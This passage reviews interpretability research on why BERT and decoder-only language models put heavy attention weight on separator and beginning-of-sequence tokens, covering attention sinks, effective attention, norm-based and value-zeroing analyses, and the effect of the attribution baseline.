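For BERT, unlike Phi-3, researchers have known since 2019 how much attention weight falls on structural tokens, and the share is very high. They suspected that many of the heads were idle, rather than concluding that BERT uses separators in place of words. Much of the later work examines this idea by studying how large weights affect the output.

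### Half of the attention on two tokens

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each passage was two consecutive paragraphs and had at most 128 tokens, including two [SEP] tokens.

Among structural tokens, [CLS] received the most weight in the early layers, [SEP] in the middle layers, and full stops and commas in the last layers. Many heads gave these tokens more than half of their total weight. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] alone received over half of all attention. That is more than 32 times the 1/64 that two [SEP] tokens in a 128-token input would receive if the heads spread their weight evenly. A separately trained version of BERT that ignores capital letters had a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

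Clark and colleagues point out that [CLS] and [SEP] occur in every input and are never masked during pre-training, when BERT learns to guess masked words. Full stops and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". A head can therefore almost always attend to at least one of these tokens.

"What Does BERT Look At?" considers the possibility that [SEP] gathers a summary of its paragraph for other heads to use, which would make attention to [SEP] an indirect way of attending to content. To build such a summary, [SEP] would have to draw on the whole paragraph, but at [SEP] positions the heads gave over 90% of their weight to the two [SEP] tokens. A summary is therefore unlikely but still possible, because the remaining weight could bring in some information over many heads and layers.

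### The no-op hypothesis

Clark and colleagues preferred another explanation. They speculated that attention to [SEP] works as a no-op when a head's function does not apply to a word. For example, the tenth head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs. On newspaper text, it picked out the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places to the left. A word like "the" has no such verb, but the softmax still makes the head's weights for that word sum to one. Equal weights would not switch the head off, because it would then output the average of all the vectors in the passage. In practice, words other than nouns gave most of their weight in this head to [SEP].

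If they are right, a large weight on [SEP] can be a sign that the head is sensitive to content. This head gives [SEP] a lot of weight at "the" and much less at a direct object, so it has to distinguish between them. The average weight on [SEP] over a passage is large because most words are not direct objects.

To test the hypothesis, they computed the gradient of the loss on masked words with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] become very small, so slightly more or less attention to [SEP] would hardly change BERT's predictions.

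If $v_j$ is the vector that position $j$ contributes, $o_i$ the head's output at position $i$ and $L$ the loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{i,j}} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}$$

The gradient with respect to a token's attention weight can be small because the token's value vector $v_j$ is short, because $v_j$ points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss, or because later layers don't use the head's output. If later layers don't use the output, the gradient would be small for every token in the head, not only for [SEP]. The gradient also measures only the effect of small changes to one weight at a time. In a real head, any weight that leaves [SEP] has to go to another token, and moving a lot of it to a word could change the output considerably.

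*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) offers evidence from a change to the softmax. It starts from the problem that transformers develop a few extremely large internal values, called outliers, which make the models hard to store at low precision. It traces these outliers to attention heads that learn to add almost nothing to the output. Suppose that [SEP] competes with 127 other tokens whose scores before the softmax are all equal. [SEP] needs a score 7.8 higher than theirs to receive 95% of the weight, and 11.8 higher to receive 99.9%. No finite lead is enough for 100%, so training keeps increasing the lead.

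The remedy gave heads another way to do nothing, either a softmax clipped so that weights can reach exactly zero or a gate that can shut off a head's output. With either change, models including BERT had much smaller outliers and performed as well as before, sometimes better. This supports the causal part of the hypothesis, that the softmax is why heads need somewhere to put their attention when they do nothing.

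### Separators after fine-tuning

Clark and colleagues studied BERT without fine-tuning it, but the worry about shortcuts mostly concerns classifiers. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They drew each head's attention weights as a square map, in which a token that receives a lot of weight from every position appears as a vertical stripe. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier on them to recognise five patterns: vertical stripes, diagonals (attention to neighbouring tokens), a mix of the two, blocks (attention within one of two sentences) and a "heterogeneous" category for the rest.

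Kovaleva and colleagues expected the vertical stripes in BERT's attention maps to fall on words that matter for the task, such as nouns or negations. They found them almost exclusively at [CLS] and [SEP], with [CLS] favoured in earlier layers and [SEP] in later ones. After fine-tuning, some heads attended more to negations or direct objects, but these weights were negligible beside those on the special tokens. They concluded that the stripes come mostly from pre-training and not from reasoning about the task.

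They also looked at the final layer's attention from [CLS], the position the classifier uses for its answer. [SEP] received the most weight on four of the tasks, and punctuation did on the other three. In SST-2, a set of film reviews, the classifier was right 92% of the time, even though every input has the same [CLS] at the start and the same [SEP] at the end, and these tokens alone can't separate good reviews from bad ones. Either the attention to [SEP] has little effect on the output, or the hidden state at [SEP] contains information from the review. In both cases, the weights don't show that BERT classifies these reviews by their format.

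Kovaleva and colleagues then disabled heads by replacing their learned attention weights with equal ones. Every task had at least one head that improved performance when disabled, with gains ranging from 0.1 points on STS-B (sentence similarity) to 1.2 points on MRPC (paraphrase detection). Disabling the entire first layer improved performance by 3.2 points on RTE, a small set of inference problems. The learned attention patterns therefore matter less than one might think. However, the experiment tests the no-op hypothesis only indirectly. Equal weights make a previously idle head add the average of all the vectors, so the result shows that BERT can tolerate this addition, not that the head contributed nothing before.

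### A large weight on a short vector

Attention weights alone don't account for the transformed vector $f(x_j)$ that each weight multiplies. Position $j$ contributes $a_{i,j} f(x_j)$ to the head's output. Suppose a head with two-dimensional vectors attends only to [SEP] and "film".

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Length of vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.09 |
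| film | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.50 |

The output is (0.39, 0.40). [SEP] has 90% of the weight, but "film" supplies 0.50 of the two weighted vectors' combined length of 0.59, or 85%. If the two weights were swapped, the output would be (2.71, 3.60), about eight times as long. The weight on [SEP] therefore shrinks the output by taking weight away from "film", but [SEP] itself adds hardly any information.

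*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the length of $a_{i,j} f(x_j)$ in pre-trained BERT, using 992 of the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues. As before, the weights were large on [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas, but these tokens generally contributed little because large weights tended to go with short vectors $f(x_j)$. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(x_j)$ was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for full stops and commas, but only −0.06 for all other tokens.

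This is what the no-op hypothesis predicts, and it explains why the gradients for [SEP] were so small. But rarer words had longer vectors across the whole vocabulary, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. The full stop is the second most frequent token in BERT's training data and [SEP] is the 28th, so separators may have short vectors partly because they are common.

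Kobayashi and colleagues checked the method against word alignments made by people. In a transformer that translates German into English, they used attention to guess which German word each English word corresponds to, and compared the guesses with the human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with the lengths of the weighted vectors. As in BERT, a structural token, the end-of-sentence marker, received heavy weights but had a short vector.

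Vector length is still an imperfect measure of influence. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a short one can matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction. Kobayashi and colleagues also didn't apply the analysis to a fine-tuned BERT classifier, so it doesn't directly cover the seven tasks that Kovaleva and colleagues studied.

### Effective attention

A second line of work removes the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output. It began with Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. Let $A$ be a head's matrix of attention weights and $T$ the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$, so that the head's output is $AT$. The left null space of $T$ consists of all row vectors $z$ with $zT = 0$. One can split each row of $A$ into a part that lies in this space, $A^{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it,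 $A^{\perp}$. Then

$$AT = (A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp})\,T = A^{\perp}T$$

because $A^{\parallel}T = 0$. Brunner and colleagues call $A^{\perp}$ the effective attention.

Suppose the transformed vectors are single numbers, 0.1 for [SEP] and 5 for "film", again with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The output is 0.59. The effective weights are about 0.002 and 0.118, which give the same output, so [SEP] loses nearly all its weight. If both numbers were 5, the effective weights would be 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the original weights. Effective attention can therefore take weight from a separator either because its vector is short or because it resembles the vectors of other tokens.

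In BERT-base, effective attention normally differs from ordinary attention only when the input has more than 64 tokens. Each head's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so the rank of $T$ is at most 64. With $n$ tokens, the left null space therefore has at least $n - 64$ dimensions, which is at least half of the available dimensions for a passage of 128 tokens. With 64 tokens or fewer, there is normally nothing to cancel. The two-dimensional example above has two tokens with independent vectors, so the effective weight of [SEP] remains 0.9, even though its contribution is tiny.

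On the same Wikipedia data, Brunner and colleagues found that raw and effective attention were identical for passages shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as passages got longer. Effective attention lacked the peak at [SEP] in the middle layers and the sharp peak at punctuation in layers 10 to 12. Full stops and commas still generally received more effective attention than [CLS] and [SEP].

They also concluded more broadly that, on long inputs, infinitely many sets of attention weights would give the same output, which makes any explanation based on the weights doubtful. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that a head can't produce all of these sets, because it computes its weights from query and key vectors of limited size, a constraint the original proof left out. The objection doesn't affect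 effective attention, since $A^{\parallel}$ cancels whether or not the head could have produced other weights.

Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one, which makes them hard to interpret as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes "efficient attention", which removes only the parts of the weights that affect neither the output nor their sum. The resulting weights can still be negative, so the paper's proof that they never are fails in general. For example, three tokens with transformed values of 0, 1 and 10 and weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 have efficient weights of −0.038, 0.063 and 0.975.

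### Effective attention on five GLUE tasks

In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) fine-tuned BERT on five GLUE tasks and replaced ordinary attention with effective attention at test time. They sorted the attention maps by pattern with the classifier from Kovaleva and colleagues. For three of these patterns, the table gives the percentage of maps before and after the replacement. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

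| Task | Vertical stripes | Stripes and diagonals | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9 → 11.5 | 15.2 → 2.8 | 4.5 → 32.6 |
| MRPC | 31.8 → 13.0 | 14.9 → 3.6 | 3.4 → 25.5 |
| QNLI | 27.9 → 5.1 | 15.2 → 3.4 | 4.7 → 29.3 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 38.5 → 33.8 |
| STS-B | 35.5 → 13.6 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 4.0 → 36.0 |

Under effective attention, vertical stripes were less common on every task, and blocks were much more common on the four tasks with sentence pairs. Sun and Marasović take this as a sign that effective attention brings out features relevant to the task. In the final layer's ordinary attention from [CLS], [SEP] was among the two kinds of token with the most weight on every task except QNLI, but under effective attention it stayed in the top two only on SST-2.

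Two problems make these numbers less reliable. First, the ordinary-attention figures for RTE and QNLI agree in four of the five categories and differ by 0.2 points in the fifth, so one of the rows may be a copying error. If the QNLI row is wrong, the drop from 27.9% to 5.1% is unreliable. Second, the pattern classifier was trained on maps of ordinary attention, which contain no negative weights.

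Input length raises a more serious doubt. SST-2 reviews average 25 tokens and MRPC pairs 58, so on many of these inputs nothing should cancel. Yet the share of vertical stripes on MRPC fell by more than half. Sun and Marasović state the condition in terms of the maximum input length, which was 128 in their experiments. If they padded shorter inputs to that length, the added rows would create a null space in the matrix, even though the softmax gives padding no weight. The calculation could then move weight from [SEP] to the padding, and the stripes would fade without any cancellation among the real tokens. The results on long Wikipedia passages don't have this problem.

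### The disagreement over [CLS]

Both methods reduce the apparent importance of [SEP] and punctuation, but their results differ for [CLS]. Kobayashi and colleagues found that [CLS] contributed little, like [SEP]. Sun and Marasović found that [CLS] received about as much effective attention as ordinary attention, both from itself and from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues had published one example, from layer 4, in which the effective weights on [CLS] and [SEP] both vanished, but they warned against concluding much from a single case.

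Sun and Marasović suggest that [SEP] is used in pre-training and [CLS] only in fine-tuning. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's pre-training also uses [CLS] to judge whether the second passage follows the first. Another possible reason is that the two groups studied different models. One was pre-trained, and the other was fine-tuned to give its answer at [CLS], where the hidden state can hold information about the whole input.

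The methods could also disagree about the same head. If the [CLS] vector is short and at right angles to all the others, the norm analysis would discount it because of its length. Effective attention would leave its weight unchanged, whatever its length, because nothing can cancel it. [CLS] could therefore make a small contribution that no other token can replace. Running both analyses on the same fine-tuned model and the same long inputs would show whether this happens. Sun and Marasović suggest a more formal comparison of the methods.

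The dispute has limited bearing on whether BERT ignores content, because [CLS] is the same in every input and so neither result makes it a format cue. But given the dispute, one can't conclude from the evidence for [SEP] that all attention to special tokens adds little to the output.

### From one head to the whole layer

A head's output is only part of what a layer produces, because a residual connection adds the position's own vector to the output of the heads and layer normalisation rescales the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues included both steps in a later paper, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). They calculated a mixing ratio, which is the length of what a position receives from other positions divided by the sum of that length and the length of what it keeps from itself. For BERT-base on Wikipedia, the average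 ratio depended heavily on which components they included.

| What the ratio includes | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and transformed vectors | 85.2% |
| The same, with the residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, with layer normalisation as well | 18.8% |

By this measure, attention to other tokens of any kind changes a hidden state only modestly in each layer. An attention map with half its weight on [SEP] therefore overstates the effect of separators even more than the norm analysis suggested.

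*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) disputes this reading of the ratio. After the first layer, the vector that the residual connection carries forward already contains information from other positions, so counting it as the token's own information understates the mixing. A second normalisation step also follows the feed-forward network. *GlobEnc* (2022) reports that the two normalisations counteract each other, so an analysis that includes only the first can mislead.

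*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes Value Zeroing, a measure that accounts for the whole layer. It sets one token's value vector to zero, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much this changes another position's hidden state at the end of the layer. The test used sentences in which one word determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" shows that the missing word is "do", not "does". BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% after, so it must have been using such cues.

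Raw attention weights were worse than random scores at picking out the cue word. Taking vector lengths into account helped considerably, and Value Zeroing did best. A second test compared each method's scores, combined over all layers, with how much the probability of the right answer fell when an "unknown" token replaced each word. For the fine-tuned model, the rank correlation was −0.07 for attention weights, 0.14 with vector lengths and 0.31 for Value Zeroing. Adding the residual connection and the first normalisation to the vector lengths lowered their correlation from 0.14 to −0.17. Even the highest correlation is low, and it may be inflated because Value Zeroing and the replacement test both work by removing information. Still, the results give little reason to treat raw attention weights as a measure of what BERT uses.

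Value Zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed because deleting a token would shift its weight onto the remaining tokens. In the two-token example, setting the vector of [SEP] to zero changes the output from (0.39, 0.40) to (0.30, 0.40). Deleting [SEP] puts all the weight on "film" and changes the output to (3, 4). When researchers delete separators to see whether a model depends on them, a large change might therefore mean only that an idle head's weight has moved from the separators to other tokens.

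## Attention to the first token in large language models

Decoder-only models such as Llama direct much of their attention at the first token, which is usually BOS. Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so BOS cannot hold information about the prompt that follows it. In BERT, a [SEP] token can attend to the whole text, so experiments are needed to show whether it has gathered information.

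### How common attention sinks are

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. The survey cites earlier work for this, most likely *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024), whose abstract has the same figure. The main text of that paper, however, puts the figure at "up to 98%" without tying it to a particular model, and it counts pairs of a head and an attending position rather than whole heads. For GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues report that the first token was the top target in 76% of such pairs and received 52% of all attention.

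A token can be the top target by a small margin. In a text of 100 tokens, a weight of just over 1% could be enough. Many studies therefore use the sink rate, the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a^{(\ell,h)}_{i,1} > \epsilon\right)$$

The sink rate is the share of attention heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports sink rates of 46.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 73.5% for the 70B model and 78.3% for the 405B model, using a threshold of 0.8. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.7% for the 8B model, using a threshold of 0.3 and different texts. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found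 that the rate also tends to fall as texts get longer, especially with a strict threshold. A sink rate is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold and text length.

The survey describes another criterion, which counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than some large multiple of the average, such as 1,000 times. In a single head, the attention weights from each position sum to one, so tokens receive a total of one on average, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. With a multiple of 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can't have a sink by this criterion.

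Su and colleagues also require a sink to contribute little information, and their examples include delimiters and [SEP]. That a fixed first token contributes little information follows from the architecture, but for delimiters and [SEP] it has to be shown case by case.

### Why the first token has no content to pass on

Let $x_1^{(\ell)}$ be the hidden state at the first position after layer $\ell$. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask hides later positions, so the first position can draw only on itself, always with a weight of 1. The whole layer acts on that one vector:

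$$x_1^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell)}\big)$$

If every prompt starts with BOS, then $x_1^{(0)}$ is the same for every prompt. It follows that $x_1^{(1)}$ is also the same, and so on up to the last layer. The output of a head at a later position $i$ then splits into two parts:

$$\text{output}_i = a_{i,1}\,u + \sum_{j=2}^{i} a_{i,j}\,x_j W_V W_O, \qquad u = x_1 W_V W_O$$

The vector $u$ is a constant for each head, so it can't contain anything about the prompt. It is the same for a multiple-choice test and an email, so a large weight on BOS is no evidence that the model relies on format.

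The weight $a_{i,1}$, however, can depend on content, like the weight on [SEP] in the BERT head that looks for direct objects. A low weight on BOS means that the head is drawing on other tokens. Barbero and colleagues examined a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head changes the hidden state a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to BOS.

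How much a head attends to the first token can depend on the kind of text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes an earlier finding about a head in Llama 2 7B that puts almost all of its attention on the first token in Wikipedia text but spreads it over many tokens in computer code. Using this head's attention weights as attribution scores would give a very high structural mass for the Wikipedia text and a low one for the code. This difference would show that the head responds to the kind of text, so the high structural mass would not mean that it ignores content.

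The term $a_{i,1}u$ can still pass on one number, the weight $a_{i,1}$, which measures how much attention position $i$ gives to BOS relative to the other tokens. But that number comes from position $i$ and those other tokens, not from BOS, and it has little effect if $u$ has a small norm.

The same argument covers any opening that never changes. If a chat template always begins with the same markers and system prompt, their hidden states are constant up to the first token that differs. The argument doesn't cover a full stop or a turn marker later in the prompt, BERT's [CLS], or a BOS token in a model altered so that it can see the prompt. *BOS Summary* (2026) mentions an analysis concluding that sinks in models that also take images hold structured, global information. This is compatible with the argument if the sinks are image patches, since the image encoder can mix information from the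 whole image into each patch.

Some models, such as Qwen and GPT-2, don't use a BOS token, so the hidden state at the first position depends on the first word, but not on anything after it. But when Peng and colleagues removed BOS from the input of Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states at the first position pointed in nearly the same direction after two layers, whatever the first word was.

### How models build the sink

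For the first token to work as a sink, its key vector must attract attention and its value vector must add little to the output. In many models, the process starts with massive activations, a few coordinates of the hidden state that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in Llama 2 7B they first appear in the output of layer 2. In later layers, the attention scores before the softmax are mostly negative, but slightly positive for tokens with massive activations. A modest gap in scores is enough to concentrate attention on one token. If BOS has a score of 1 and 99 other tokens each have a score of −5, BOS receives 80% of the weight.

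The first token's hidden state is a very long vector, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that this token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. This is possible because normalisation before the attention step removes the hidden state's length and keeps only its direction, which the value matrix can turn into a short vector. The key is also short, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so its attention scores are still high.

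Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out the steps for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query vector, so the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ includes the term

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$$

This term doesn't depend on $i$. If it is large for $j = 1$, it pushes every position to attend to the first one, whatever token is there. The circuit that makes it large has three parts.

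1. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for the first position to the first token's embedding.
2. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns this position vector into one with extreme values in three coordinates.
3. In later layers, the key matrices and query biases combine to give those same three coordinates a large effect on the score.

To test the circuit, they changed one part at a time on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, from film reviews, maths problems and code. The table shows the average weight that tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first position in layers 4 to 11.

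| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| All feed-forward networks skipped | 0.283 |
| Key weights set to zero at the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Key weights set to zero at three random coordinates | 0.563 |

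Erasing the first token made no difference to the sink in GPT-2, but erasing the token's positional information almost eliminated it. The sink therefore doesn't depend on the token's content. The circuit explains only part of the sink, since nearly half of the attention weight remained without the query biases.

Other models must do it differently. Many have no query biases, and Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in models without position vectors or without feed-forward networks. For Llama, Peng and colleagues argue that the causal mask itself marks the first position. Every later position averages several value vectors, and averages of vectors that point in different directions are shorter. If the value vectors have length 1 and an average dot product of $\rho$ with one another, the expected squared length of a head's output is

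$$\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_j a_{i,j}^2$$

At the first position, the sum and the length are both 1. With ten equal weights and $\rho = 0.25$, the length is about 0.57. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the 65th. Feed-forward networks can detect this difference and amplify it into a massive activation.

### Why models learn sinks

The most common explanation is surplus attention, which is the no-op hypothesis about BERT's [SEP] applied to the first token. Kaul and colleagues add that the first token is the only one that every position can draw on. They tested this by adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

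$$a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

With this change, a head can give every token a weight near zero. If 100 tokens all have a score of −10, their weights sum to about 0.5%. Kaul and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters that differed only in the softmax. The first token received 46% of all attention with the ordinary softmax and 4% with the new one. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 22.9 and 22.7 respectively, so the model without a sink predicted text about as well.

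Another experiment removed the causal mask among the first ten tokens, and the sink moved to the fifth. This supports the idea that the mask determines where the sink forms. It also shows that a sink need not have a constant hidden state, because the fifth token could attend to nine others.

Barbero and colleagues think sinks serve to control over-mixing. Attention outputs are averages, and after many layers of averaging the hidden states at different positions can become too similar to be useful. A change in one word can reach another position along many paths through the layers, and its influence along each path depends on the product of the attention weights. None of these paths can go through BOS, since BOS attends only to itself. A head that gives BOS 90% of its weight leaves only 10% for such paths.

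"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" reports that when "greatest" was changed to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare, the effect on the hidden states of Gemma 7B spread much further without the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token than with it. The paper's theory predicts this, but a model without its usual first token may also behave abnormally for other reasons. The paper also compares models of about 120 million parameters trained on texts of different lengths. Attention sinks were nearly absent at 128 tokens and became common with longer texts, while all the models had a similar loss. Yet the GPT-2 models that Kaul and colleagues trained had strong sinks with texts of at most 256 tokens. Those models were trained on about eight times as much text, so the length of training probably matters as well.

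Ran-Milo proved that a sink is unavoidable in an artificial task. Each sequence starts with BOS and contains one trigger token among tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except BOS, and at every other position it must output zero.

In a model with one attention layer, the weight on BOS must approach 1 at every position except the trigger as the error approaches zero. The output at those positions should be zero, so if an ordinary token received substantial weight there, the value matrix would have to map its vector to almost nothing. But the same value matrix applies at the trigger, where the output is an average that includes that token's vector, so the matrix can't erase it. The weight therefore has to go to BOS, whose vector isn't part of the average. For models with several layers, the proof shows only that some layer has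 a sink at some position.

The theorem shows that a head which is active only after a trigger can need a sink because of the softmax. It doesn't show that language models in general need sinks, since the task is artificial and BOS has no content in it by design. Ran-Milo also constructed a model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one. This model solves the task exactly and gives BOS no weight.

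The surplus-attention and over-mixing explanations are compatible, since an idle head also mixes less information between tokens. Kaul and colleagues ran the cleaner test, because they changed only the softmax and trained the model from scratch. Under both explanations, a head that puts nearly all its weight on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token adds very little at that position.

### Gated attention

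Gated attention, like the gates tried in BERT, gives a head another way to be idle. The model computes a gate $g_i$ from the hidden state at position $i$ and multiplies the head's output by it:

$$\text{output}_i = \Big(g_i \odot \sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}\,x_j W_V\Big) W_O$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing wherever its weight goes.

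Peng and colleagues compared models of about 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens. At one learning rate, the ordinary model had a sink rate of 54.1% and averaged 52.3% on five multiple-choice benchmarks. With gated attention, the sink rate was 0.5% and the average was 54.6%. Another model reserved some coordinates of the hidden state for the first position, which makes sinks form more easily. It had a sink rate of 71.3% and also averaged 54.6%.

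Peng and colleagues conclude that a higher sink rate goes with better performance. The gated model is a clear exception, and the ordinary models don't fit the pattern either. Of the three they trained at different learning rates, the one with the lowest sink rate (33.2%) had the highest average performance (54.0%). A model evidently needs some way to keep heads idle, but a sink is only one way to do that.

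Comparing attention maps between architectures is risky. An ordinary model may give BOS half of its attention and a gated one hardly any, although both use the prompt equally well. In the gated model, the gate shows whether a head is active, but a map of the attention weights omits it. The map can also make an idle head appear to use content. The weights in a gated head still sum to one, so an idle head may give a large weight to a content word even though the gate then multiplies the head's output by zero.

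### Expendable heads and an indispensable token

If sink heads are mostly idle, removing them should do little harm. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by their average weight on BOS and zeroed the output of the highest-ranked ones. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% for Gemma 3 4B and 64.9% to 64.3% for Qwen3 4B.

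The same pruning reduced accuracy more on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require a written solution. Accuracy fell from 49.1% to 44.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 39.2% to 26.3% for Gemma 3 4B, and from 86.1% to 31.7% for Qwen3 4B. This may be because Sok and colleagues ranked the heads on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A head that is idle on those questions may be active in a long calculation, much as the Llama 2 head was active on code and idle on Wikipedia. A high weight on BOS therefore shows only that a head did little on the texts tested, and the model may still need it for others.

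The effect of removing BOS itself varies widely between models. The table combines results from Barbero and colleagues (the two small models) and Peng and colleagues (the others), all with a threshold of 0.3. The loss measures prediction error. Because the test texts differ, losses can only be compared within a row.

| Model | Sink rate with → without BOS | Loss with → without BOS |
|---|---|---|
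| 120M parameters, BOS always first in training | 90.8% → 0.05% | 2.69 → 7.56 |
| 120M parameters, no fixed BOS in training | 65.1% → 65.2% | 2.69 → 2.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% → 89.4% | 2.66 → 2.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% → 79.5% | 3.22 → 3.32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5% → 1.9% | 2.44 → 2.39 |

In the first model, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. The Llama models' predictions hardly worsened, because the models formed a new sink on the first word within two layers. Mistral lost nearly all of its sink, yet its predictions improved slightly. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens can't always attend to the first one, so the model had to develop other ways to keep heads idle.

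It may seem odd that a model can lose many of its sink heads but not the token they attend to. The difference lies in what happens to the head's output. Suppose a head gives BOS a weight of 0.95, and the value vector of BOS is zero. The remaining 0.05 goes to words whose weighted average has length 2, so the output has length 0.1. Pruning the head changes this to 0, which is a small change. If one removes BOS and the other scores stay the same, each remaining weight becomes

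$$a'_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j}}{1 - a_{i,1}}$$

which is 20 times as large as before. The output now has length 2, and the head adds an average of words that it had previously kept out. When most heads in a model do this at once, the hidden states can change beyond recognition.

A removal method would therefore give BOS a huge score in the first of these models, and the score would be correct in the sense that the output does depend on BOS. But a model ignores content completely only if its output stays the same when the rest of the prompt changes and BOS stays in place, and removing BOS does not test this. Since BOS is the same in every prompt, any difference between the outputs for two prompts must come from the rest of the text. The small model's loss of 2.69 with BOS in place shows that it was using the preceding words to predict the next one, which it could no longer do properly without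 BOS.

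## How attribution methods can themselves put mass on structural tokens

A small model that relies on the BOS token fails without it, although the token contains no information about the prompt. A token's score therefore depends on what the input is compared with. With Integrated Gradients (IG), changing the baseline can move attribution mass onto or off structural tokens, even though the model, text and output stay the same.

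### A product of structure and content

A small example is enough to prove this. Suppose that a model's output is

$$F(s,c) = s \cdot c$$

where $s$ stands for the structure and equals 1 in every text, and $c$ stands for the content and is either +1 or −1. On real texts the output is simply $c$, so only the content ever changes it.

If the baseline is zero for both inputs, IG moves through the points $(\alpha, \alpha c)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is $\alpha c$ for the structure and $\alpha$ for the content, which gives

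$$A_s = (1-0)\int_0^1 \alpha c \, d\alpha = \frac{c}{2}, \qquad A_c = (c-0)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \frac{c}{2}$$

The scores add up to $c$, as completeness requires, but half of the attribution goes to an input that is the same in every text.

Now let the baseline be $(s', 0)$, with the structure starting from some other value. The same calculation gives

$$A_s = \frac{(1-s')\,c}{2}, \qquad A_c = \frac{(1+s')\,c}{2}$$

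If the baseline keeps the structure at its real value, $s' = 1$, all the attribution goes to the content. Setting $s' = -1$ instead gives it all to the structure, and values in between can produce any split.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores describe the input and not the baseline. Here $F(s', 0) = 0$ for every value of $s'$, so all of them pass the check and it can't be used to choose between them.

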